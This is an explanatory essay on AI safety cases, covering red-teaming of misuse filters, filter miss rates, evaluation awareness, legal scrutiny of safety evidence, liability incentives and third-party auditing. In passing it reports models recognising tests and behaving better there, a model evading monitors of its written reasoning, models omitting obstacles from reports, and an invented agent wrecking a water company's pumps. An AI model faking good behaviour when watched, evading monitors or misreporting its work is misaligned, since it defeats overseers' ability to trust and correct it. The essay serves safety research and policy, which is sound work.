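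The uncertainty about where the fuel came from matters less than BAE Systems' comment implies. A ban on refuelling would have prevented an overflow but not a leaking coupling. Keeping the duct cool in flight, or keeping fuel away from it, would have dealt with both. Haddon-Cave's conclusion therefore seems right for a safety case that included the decision to fix the hazards it found. A better-written report delivered to the same distracted team would have been much less likely to save the crew.

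The delay in replacing the Nimrod was another but-for cause like the speeding streetcar. The RAF had planned to replace the Nimrod by 2006, and Haddon-Cave thinks XV230 would probably have been out of service by September if the new aircraft had arrived on time. Delay generally makes an ageing aircraft more dangerous because its couplings wear. But if the fuel came from an overflow, age had little to do with the accident, and the delay only kept a badly designed aircraft flying for longer.

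It is harder to establish whether the bad safety case was worse than none. The danger had existed since about 1989, long before anyone wrote a safety case. Haddon-Cave thinks such documents give people a false sense of security, and the UK government's manual adds that a belief in fire suppression could discourage further thought about fire. This may well have happened inside the project team, but it can't have happened to crews who had never heard of the document.

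### What carries over to AI

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the history of such disasters to AI. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into categories.) The paper describes audits and documentation that focus on the model as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", because people perform them without asking how they lead to safe outcomes. It also argues that a system can fail when every component meets its specification, and that people usually knew about the hazards behind major accidents and failed to act. The Nimrod crash closely fits the point about components but only partly fits the one about known hazards, since people knew about the leaks and the hot duct but had not connected them.

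It is fair to call safety cases unvalidated, but that doesn't mean they are useless. Kroll and colleagues argue from accidents, which leaves out every time a safety case led someone to fix a hazard, for example by moving a pipe. Wilkinson similarly thinks a paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives the Nimrod too much weight and overlooks the record of safety cases in North Sea oil and gas. *Safety Cases*, itself written by safety researchers, still asks which methods could produce good evidence that the practice works.

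An AI developer can also claim a protection that does not exist, like the Nimrod's imaginary suppression system. It may write that a filter guards its model when the filter runs in the chat product but not in the version it sells to other companies. An engineer can check by sending every product that uses the model a prompt the filter should block. Past success also misleads people in both aviation and AI. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX had already worked on a military tanker. The two versions differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A developer makes the same kind of argument when it cites the clean record of its last model.

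Haddon-Cave's advice to write safety cases in-house needs more care when applied to AI. For the Nimrod, it meant giving the work to the RAF, whose own crews could die if the safety case was wrong. An AI developer assessing its own model is more like BAE Systems, the manufacturer, assessing its own design, because most of the people at risk are outside the company.

AI developers also lack most of the kinds of evidence that the Nimrod safety case left out. Engineers know how fuel systems fail, and the RAF had decades of leak reports. A new model has no service record at release, and its successor may arrive before it has much of one. An honest safety case for a new model should therefore list many open hazards, and readers should be suspicious if it lists none. Feakins and colleagues add that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, whereas AI developers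 tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Removing dangerous biology from the training data is one of the few AI design decisions supported by good experimental evidence.

A hosted model builds up an operating record quickly, and its developer can change the model in a day, which nobody could do with a fleet of Nimrods. But a clean record is weaker evidence of safety when a model is used so heavily. If a million conversations pass without a particular serious failure, the true rate could still be three in a million, which would mean 300 failures a day at 100 million daily conversations. Attackers make the record even less reliable, because a gap in a filter attracts people who want to exploit it, whereas a gap in a duct's insulation does not make a fuel leak more likely.

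## A safety case that links a hazard to a control

An AI developer has to state which safeguard blocks which path to harm, how well it does so, and what evidence supports these claims. Otherwise, its safety case may rely on a protection that doesn't exist, as the Nimrod's did.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after a fire at Windscale in 1957. Regulators began to set goals and leave operators to show how they met those goals, because fixed rules tend to lag behind a changing industry. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, were among the first to work out how this approach could apply to the most advanced AI models.

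### Claim, argument and evidence

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives set how safe the system has to be. The arguments link the evidence to the conclusion that the system meets those objectives, and the scope lists the conditions under which the arguments hold. Readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The main claim must also be about outcomes, for example that the risk of a mass-casualty attack is below some level. A claim about process, such as "We followed industry standards", is not enough.

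A safety case is about one system, unlike a safety framework. The developer has to show that the model complies with the framework and explain why a model that complies is safe enough.

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a novice write ransomware, and its evidence is that the model solved only two of 40 hacking exercises. The developer hasn't explained why a model that fails those exercises can't help with ransomware, which might be easier than the exercises. Feakins and colleagues found the same gap in a published template, which goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting them.

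Buhl and colleagues give the example of an objective that the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Showing this by observation alone, at the 95% confidence level, would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event, so almost all the support for such a number has to come from the argument.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do serious damage. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could do serious damage and argues that safeguards prevent it. As models improve, developers have to rely more on control cases, which are harder to make.

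### A template for misuse, step by step

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for an imaginary developer that hosts an AI assistant. The developer claims that, with its safeguards running, the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The attackers in the example are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

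Experts use tests of the model's abilities to argue that only one path to harm, such as writing a computer virus, matters. They then write a set of requests that a novice on that path would make. Red-teamers try to get the assistant to answer these requests, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). This produces a curve for each red-teamer that shows how many requests they got answered for the time they spent evading the safeguards.

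Red-teaming is useful only if the red-teamers are at least as good as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them bonuses for success and make sure they own no shares in the company. The red-teamers could buy jailbreaks on the black market and start with the easiest requests. According to AISI, a red team's failure to break a safeguard is convincing only if the team was capable and had good incentives.

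The developer tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. Another team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts. If a new account takes three days to get and a red-teamer would have lost four accounts, the developer adds 12 days.

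Next, the developer converts lost time into risk:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds. In the calculation, safeguards help by using up the attacker's time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five novices try each year and each gives up after 100 days. With the internet alone, 3% succeed. With an unguarded model, 4% would succeed after 50 days and 10% after 100. If evading the safeguards takes up half of a novice's time, 100 days with the guarded model give the same result as 50 days with the unguarded one, so 4% succeed. The expected number of successful attacks per year is 0.15 without the model, 0.5 with the unguarded model and 0.2 with the guarded one. The safeguards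 remove 0.3 of the 0.35 attacks the model would have added, or about 86%.

When safeguards are very strong, the formula can give the implausible result that the assistant reduces harm. If evading them took 90 of the 100 days, the calculated chance of success could fall below 3% because the attacker would have lost so much time. A real attacker would probably give up on the assistant and go back to the internet, so the developer should treat a negative result as zero added harm.

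After launch, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, and the developer promises to correct any dangerous change within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak suddenly appearing that defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, because a novice needs time to complete an attack. But the developer's month doesn't start until it notices the problem. If criminals share the jailbreak privately for ten weeks before the developer hears of it, a one-month response comes too late.

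The weakest part of the template is the evidence for that promise. To support the claim that the developer will respond within a month, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's policy of responding within a month. They support the claim that the safeguards will stay in place mainly by citing the same set of commitments. A written policy is weak evidence that a company will act on what it knows, and several of the earlier cases depended on whether it would. The dates of past fixes would be much better evidence, as would the response time in an unannounced drill where someone hands the safeguards team a working jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues recommend drills as preparation, but the results would also belong in the safety case.

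The template also deals mainly with a finished model, a criticism Feakins and colleagues make of AI safety cases in general. To reduce the risk of a model helping with chemical or biological weapons, a developer could start by considering what is in the training data, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add safeguards for whatever risk remained. Finally, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more to reduce it.

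### Two filters

Most developers use several safeguards at once, but multiplying their miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose one filter misses 5% of attempts to get help with ransomware and another misses 10%. If their failures are independent, the second filter catches nine in ten of the attempts that get past the first, and together they miss 0.5%. If the second filter fails on every attempt that the first one misses, together they miss 5%, the same as the first filter alone.

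As in the earlier biology example, an attacker who makes 20 separate attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success if the filters miss 5%, compared with about 10% if they miss 0.5%. A developer that assumes independence without checking could therefore greatly overstate its protection.

The failures are likely to overlap. The same company probably built both filters, perhaps from the same training examples, so a request in an uncommon dialect or split across 20 messages may fool both. Attackers also keep looking until they find something that both filters miss. The overlap is likely to be smaller if the filters use different information, for example if one checks the text and the other monitors accounts for suspicious behavior over several weeks.

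The developer can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 50 will get past the first filter. If the second catches 45 of them, the failures look independent. If it catches only 10, the pair misses 4% of all attempts.

### One complete entry

An entry for this hazard could look like the following invented example, in which the developer hosts the model and uses the two filters just described.

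| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Path to harm | Someone who can't program gets the model to write ransomware and uses it to lock a hospital's computers |
| Control | Two filters, either of which can block an answer |
| Claimed effect | Together, the filters miss no more than 1% of attempts |
| Test | In May, 12 outside red-teamers made 2,000 attempts with both filters running, and ten succeeded |
| Conditions | Version 5.0, in the chat product, in English or Spanish, in conversations of up to 50 messages |
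| Monitoring signal | The number of successes among 300 new attempts that paid testers make each week |
| Person responsible | The head of misuse safeguards, who can switch off code generation without anyone's approval |
| Result that would refute the claim | Six or more successes in one week, or a single method that works on most requests |

The path to harm is the part developers most often neglect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Writing down the path makes the control's limits obvious. These filters do not stop a criminal who buys ready-made ransomware, so a 1% miss rate does not mean 99% fewer attacks on hospitals. To make a claim about attacks, the developer would need a trial with novices or a calculation like the one in the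 template.

The claimed miss rate is 1%, although the filters missed only 0.5% of attempts in the test (10 of 2,000). If the attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.85% at the 95% confidence level. They are not fully independent, because the 12 testers will have reused their favourite tricks, so it is sensible to leave a margin above that.

The developer chose six successes as the limit by weighing false alarms against missed problems. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, six or more successes will occur by chance about once every four years. If the second filter stops adding anything and the rate rises to 5%, the weekly test will almost certainly show it in the first week. A rise to 2% would reach the limit in a little over half of all weeks, so the developer would probably notice within a month. Six successes would not prove that the rate is above 1%, since filters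 with a miss rate of exactly 1% would produce that many in about one week in 12. The developer accepts these false alarms because they only require a retest, whereas a missed problem could shut down a hospital.

The person responsible needs the power to act. If the head of safeguards has to persuade the product team first, the entry should name whoever can make the decision.

### Does the evidence carry over to real use?

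The May test showed how the filters on one version of the model performed against 12 people. By November, the developer wants to rely on that test for a newer version with millions of users. It must therefore argue that the test resembles real use, and that argument can fail in several ways.

Test results can look much better than they should if a model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. The developer will then measure a failure rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true figure. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

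The developer could correct for this if it knew how many tests the model recognised. It can count the tests in which the model writes that it may be in a test, but this count is a minimum because the model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

Test recognition matters most for evidence about the model's own behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request or obeys a restriction, and less for the ransomware filters, which are separate programs. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer could not reuse that argument for GPT-6.2 Astra without new evidence. They also argued that a model was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, and this argument remains more plausible.

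Evidence from real use helps because the model is less likely to identify the situation as a test. METR has proposed working with developers to analyse incidents inside the companies and to examine whether training is hiding evidence of worse misalignment. Training could do this because a model trained not to misbehave in tests may learn only to recognise the tests.

Frequent model updates are a more ordinary problem. OpenAI published four safety documents in 75 days in 2026: the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* on 7 October, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November. If a safety case takes three months to write and review, the company may have replaced the model before anyone approves the document.

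The tests can change as well as the models. The October update has a separate section on jailbreaks spread over several messages. The contents list for the GPT-6.1 Terra addendum shows no such section, although OpenAI may have covered these jailbreaks under another heading. Someone who wants to know whether a result still holds needs results from the same test on both versions.

In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues would require a new safety case after further training that uses more than 10% of the computation of the original training, or after a year's worth of expected improvement from better prompting and tools. These thresholds suit an inability case, since a model usually needs a lot of training to gain dangerous abilities. But a little training can weaken a model's refusals, so the thresholds are poorly suited to a control case. For the ransomware entry, the developer should repeat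 the 300 attempts before every update, however small.

The last problem is settings that nobody tested. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The GPT-6.2 models are an example. In two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the problem. A company that uses the same models through its own software doesn't automatically get those instructions, so the improvement may not apply to it.

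Habli and colleagues point out that most safety cases for frontier models consider a model's abilities apart from any particular use. A hospital that builds the model into its software therefore needs its own safety case. Clymer and colleagues also concede that the template is hard to apply when an attacker needs only a few answers or can cause harm within days, because the developer would have no time to respond.

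### What a US court would ask

Suppose someone uses the model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues. The developer will want an expert to testify that its filters were good, and the hospital will want one to testify that better filters would have stopped the attack. In federal courts, which are hearing at least one of the Florida State University suits, the judge applies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to decide whether the jury hears these experts. The side offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. California's courts, where the Raine and Doe cases are pending, screen experts' reasoning similarly under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012).

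In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors that help a judge decide whether a scientific method is reliable. They are whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. The list is flexible, and in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) the Court extended the judge's screening role to testimony from engineers and other technical experts.

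The ransomware entry does fairly well on these questions. The claim is testable, and the developer stated in advance what would refute it. The developer measured the filters' miss rate and gave a margin of error, but should also report how often the filters block harmless requests. Peer review is harder because publishing the successful attacks would help criminals. The developer can instead publish its method and scoring rules and show the attacks to outside experts in confidence.

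Red-teaming also has an error rate, because a team can miss weaknesses. A method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake can also estimate how many weaknesses remain unknown. Suppose two teams search separately. The first finds 20 weaknesses and the second finds 15, including ten that the first also found. Since the second team found half of the weaknesses the first team found, it probably found about half of all of them, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain unknown. If the teams had only three weaknesses in common, the estimated total would be 100, with 68 still unknown. Both estimates are probably too low, because they assume that every weakness is equally easy to find.

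Under the Supreme Court's decision in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), a judge may admit the test results but exclude an expert's conclusion if the gap between it and the data is too great. An expert could probably testify that the filters missed ten of 2,000 attempts, but probably not that they therefore prevented 99% of hospital attacks. The calculation of expected harm falls somewhere in between. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and a lawyer for the other side would certainly quote that description to challenge it.

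It also matters when the developer did the work. When *Daubert* went back to the appeals court in 1995, the judges gave more weight to research that experts had done independently of the lawsuit than to opinions they had formed in order to testify. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern about documents in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), where a railroad wanted to use a statement its train driver had given two days after an accident at a crossing. The Court refused to treat the statement as an ordinary business record because the "primary utility" of such reports was "in litigating, not in railroading".

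A developer that writes its safety case after an accident will probably face the same objection if it offers the document as proof that the model was safe. The hospital doesn't have that problem, because the rules generally let one side use the other side's statements against it. A late safety case may therefore help the victim more than the developer. A safety case written before launch is stronger evidence for the developer, especially if successive versions record a failed test, a new filter and a retest. If every version reached the same conclusion whatever the tests showed, the document probably did not guide any decisions.

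The hospital may struggle to find an expert. Ramakrishnan notes that many people with the right knowledge have worked for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, while independent evaluators depend on those companies for access to models. A well-documented safety case would reduce this problem, because an outside statistician could check the ransomware test without having worked on a language model.

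### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks safety cases are the wrong tool. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort how people form beliefs, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

People who have to argue that a model is safe will look for tests that it passes, which can distort their argument even if nobody lies. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing any one test. If the team runs five independent tests and builds its argument on the best result, it has an 83% chance of at least one pass to cite (1 − 0.7⁵). The Nimrod team made a similar mistake by setting out to show that the aircraft was safe.

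Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's criticism applies more to how AI developers have used safety cases than to the method itself. In established safety engineering, people gather evidence about risks throughout development and organise it in the safety case, so collecting evidence and writing the case are largely the same work.

This is a good answer to the claim that safety cases replace evidence, but it doesn't remove the pressure to reach a particular conclusion. A company that wants to launch in June will want a favourable argument by May, even if its engineers have been collecting evidence for two years.

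The developer can reduce the pressure by committing to its tests before seeing any results and reporting all of them. It can also give the same data to a second team whose job is to argue that the model is dangerous. AISI includes such "countercases" among the evidence it wants, but they only add paperwork if the second team never delays a launch.

### Liability as a reason not to look

A developer that follows all this advice creates a detailed record of its model's dangers. Ramakrishnan explains that such a record can help a victim prove both what caused the harm and that the company knew about the risk. That knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation to punish very bad conduct. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products have the same legal reason to avoid looking for dangers, but regulators can require them to test or report. AI developers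 face much weaker requirements.

An invented example shows how strong the temptation can be. A model has a 20% chance of containing a fault. A test that would reveal the fault costs $1 million, and fixing it would cost $30 million, mostly because of the delay. If the company launches without knowing about the fault, it expects to pay $20 million in damages. Victims would lose $50 million, but many of them couldn't prove their case. If the company launches knowing about the fault, it expects to pay $60 million.

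| Choice | Expected cost today | With a $40 million penalty for not testing | With test results barred as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $4 million | $12 million | $4 million |
| Test and fix any fault | $7 million | $7 million | $7 million |
| Test and ignore any fault | $13 million | $13 million | $5 million |

Today the company's cheapest choice is not to test, even though fixing the fault would cost less than the harm it prevents. Penalizing the company when a fault it didn't test for injures someone makes testing and fixing the cheapest choice. If victims were instead barred from using the test results, the company would still prefer not to test, and if it did test, ignoring the fault would become cheaper than fixing it.

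Ramakrishnan suggests several penalties that legislatures could consider. A developer that wrongfully injures someone could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to investigate risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for failing to hire such experts. A developer could also owe more if it lacked a specific precaution that a comparable company used and that might plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. This last penalty rewards working controls most directly, though it could push companies to copy a rival's useless precaution to avoid liability.

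Alongside any such penalties, he wants a law that requires developers to investigate risks and empowers independent parties to check that they do. Strict liability would not solve the problem either, because evidence that a company knew about a danger would still increase the damages juries award.

Others favour safe harbours, which protect a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. Aviation has a narrow one. A US pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. It has brought the authorities many reports of near misses.

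A safe harbour's conditions determine whether it reduces risk. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025 would shield AI developers from some lawsuits over tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers, provided that they publish and update certain documents about their models. Developers would have a strong reason to write the documents, but less reason to fix the problems the documents describe. A better condition would require the developer to run the test, report the fault, fix it by a deadline and pass a retest by someone else. In the example, testing would become the company's cheapest choice only if that protection were worth more than $3 million to it.

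## Outside audits: what auditors answer for and when audits change conduct

An outside retest is useful only if the auditor tests carefully and reports the result honestly. Liability for careless audits gives auditors one reason to do so. The rules for choosing, paying and checking auditors also matter, and there is better evidence about their effects than about the effects of liability.

### The auditor and the mountaineer

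In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered how far an auditor's liability extends. The society, a small lender owned by its members, offered lifetime mortgages, which are usually repaid when the borrower dies or moves into care. To protect itself against rising borrowing costs, it entered into long-term interest rate swaps, contracts that gain value when rates rise and lose value when they fall. A lender normally has to show those gains and losses in its accounts every year. Under an exception called hedge accounting, it can set them against opposite changes in the value of the loans if the swaps and loans match closely enough.

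Grant Thornton, the auditor of Manchester Building Society, wrongly advised the society every year from 2006 that it could use hedge accounting. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, *Manchester Building Society (Appellant) v Grant Thornton UK LLP (Respondent)* (2021), the resulting accounts hid a severe mismatch between the society's swaps, which had lost value, and its mortgages. Grant Thornton realised its mistake in 2013. The corrected accounts showed that the society had too little capital to satisfy its regulator, so it closed the swaps early, at a cost of more than £32 million, and sued Grant Thornton.

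Two lower courts refused to make Grant Thornton pay that cost. The High Court judge attributed the losses to the market, according to Bird & Bird's *UKSC sets out approach to determine the scope*. The Court of Appeal held that Grant Thornton had taken responsibility only for correct accounting advice, not for the decision to buy swaps, according to JD Supra.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that a court should ask "what risk the duty was supposed to guard against" and whether the loss resulted from that risk. The society had needed to know whether hedge accounting would let it run this business without sudden demands for more capital, and it then faced such a demand. The Court halved the damages because the society had pursued its plan too ambitiously. After this and other deductions, Grant Thornton owed £13.4 million, according to New Law Journal's *Auditor sued for hedge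 accounting losses* (2021).

The rule came from *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague* (1996), known as SAAMCO, in which the House of Lords limited the liability of valuers who had overvalued property for lenders. Lord Hoffmann explained it with the example of a mountaineer who is worried about his knee. A doctor examines the knee carelessly and tells him it is fit. The mountaineer goes on an expedition and suffers an injury unrelated to his knee. The doctor's mistake is a but-for cause of the injury, because the man would have cancelled the trip if the diagnosis had been correct. But the doctor isn't liable, because his job was to protect the man from the risks of climbing with a bad knee, not from every danger on a mountain. The law firm DAC Beachcroft quotes the Supreme Court as saying that the court's own test makes the same point.

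Courts can check the answer by asking whether the loss would still have happened if the professional's statement had been true. The doctor is not liable, because the mountaineer would have suffered the same injury with a healthy knee. Grant Thornton is liable, because the society would have avoided its loss if the swaps had matched the mortgages as the firm advised. The Supreme Court uses this test only to cross-check its analysis of the duty's purpose. It also dropped the rigid division of cases into "advice" and "information", a change that Hargreaves (2026), in *Case review*, calls a watershed. Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but preferred to ask whether the loss was caused by what made the advice wrong, which is close to the tortious-aspect requirement.

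### What an AI auditor would answer for

In the earlier example, a developer promised to monitor its agents' traffic but switched the monitor off in February, and in March one of its agents wrecked a water company's pumps. Suppose two careless auditors had reviewed this developer. One certified that its framework covered all ten topics on the legal list, overlooking a missing topic. The other certified, without testing it, that the monitor worked.

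The agent would still have wrecked the pumps if the framework had been complete, but a working monitor would probably have stopped the attack. On the Supreme Court's reasoning, only the auditor who certified the monitor could be liable for the pumps. The auditor who read the documents was supposed to protect people from an incomplete framework, which did not cause the damage.

The water company would face another obstacle, because it was not the auditor's client. English courts have been reluctant to help third parties who lose only property. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank within days. The House of Lords held that his employer, which certified ships, owed no duty of care to the cargo's owners. People who are physically injured have a better chance. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that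 those who had certified a light aircraft as airworthy owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in it. In the United States, a federal court in 1967 allowed a negligence claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved a fire extinguisher that exploded.

An auditor can limit its liability by certifying less. Suppose it charges $50,000 to check that a framework covers the required topics and $400,000 to test the monitor. If there is a 3% chance that it carelessly approves a broken monitor, and a 10% chance that a broken monitor then leads to $50 million in damages, certifying the monitor adds $150,000 of expected liability. With that added to the price, the more useful audit costs $550,000, 11 times as much as the topic check, so a developer that only needs to say it has had an audit will buy the topic check.

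### Well designed, and working all year

Accountants assess a control's design separately from its operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the problem when people use it as intended. It operated effectively if people used it that way throughout the period under review. SOC 2 is a common type of audit report on how companies protect customers' data. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period of months.

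A filter that scores each message separately is badly designed for a danger that builds up over hundreds of messages, as it did in Adam Raine's case. The filter could miss that danger even if it ran continuously all year. The developer's traffic monitor was well designed for catching agents that probe other companies' networks, but it did not operate after February.

An auditor who visits only on 31 December can easily miss a control that was off in the spring. If a monitor was off for 37 days of the year, an auditor who checks 25 random days has about a 94% chance of picking at least one of them. If it was off for only six days, the chance falls to 35%. Software has an advantage over human controls because it can keep a log of all 365 days for the auditor to read. But a log may show only that the monitor was running. To find out whether it was catching anything, someone has to send it harmless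 imitation attacks throughout the year.

The design of an AI safeguard is harder to judge than that of most financial controls. An accountant can reason out whether requiring two signatures on large payments would stop a dishonest clerk, but nobody can tell from a filter's description whether it will stop a skilled red-teamer, so the auditor has to attack the filter. The next update can also change the result, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

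### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and recertification by the regulator every two years, and they could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some readings.

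Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
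- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, compared with about a fifth of the repeat readings.

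The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at factories under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports put mainly the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was below half the limit.

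This is strong evidence that the design of an audit system matters. The researchers assigned the rules at random, so the results can't be explained by cleaner factories choosing better auditors. They also measured the pollution itself, whereas most research on audits examines only the reports.

The result for pollution is less certain than the one for honesty. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of it, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings. The experiment also can't show which of the new rules were responsible, because the factories got them all together. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began, which hints that the bonus mattered. Over a longer period, the engineers who repeated the readings might have started to collude with the auditors.

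### Why a chimney is easier to check than a model

The law limits a factory's emissions in milligrams, and two teams with the same equipment can measure the same chimney ten days apart. If their readings differ widely across many factories, someone is probably making up numbers.

The risk from an AI model has no such unit. If one auditor gets past a filter in two of 200 attempts and a second team does so in 12 of 200, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. But the second team may have been more skilled, or the developer may have updated the model between the tests. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. And while a factory emits pollution every working day, the worst harms from AI are rare, so an auditor has to estimate them from weaker signs.

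A developer can test auditors by secretly training a known fault into a copy of a model and checking whether they find it. Doing the same with Gujarat's factories would have been hard. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal, and the team that could only use the model from outside did not. A regulator could give auditors such copies and base part of their pay on how many of the faults they find. That would catch both dishonest and incompetent auditors, but it would test them only on the kinds of fault someone thought to plant.

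### Who pays AI auditors

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, is the first state law to require independent audits of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million will need an audit every year. Six companies promised to hire outside auditors much sooner when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has no legal force, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

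| | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor examines | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers choose at random; a central fund pays | Measured emissions | The regulator can close the factory |
| AI Assurance Levels | The proposal calls for alternatives to payment by the developer | The company's claims, systems and practices | The board and sometimes a regulator see the full report |
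| Illinois | The developer | Compliance with the section on safety frameworks | The auditor makes recommendations; the attorney general can seek a fine |
| White House Accord | The developer | "Model safety" | The company's own team responds, and a board committee oversees it |

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the company under audit hired the auditor. Illinois and the accord use the same arrangement. Illinois requires the audits to be independent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but a developer can still put pressure on an auditor it hires.

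Much of that pressure comes from the auditor's hope of future work. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for six years. If a bad report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, the auditor's expected loss from reporting honestly is $1.2 million, even if its fee for the year is fixed. The pressure is worse because few companies are large enough to fall under the Illinois law, so an auditor that loses one client may struggle to replace it.

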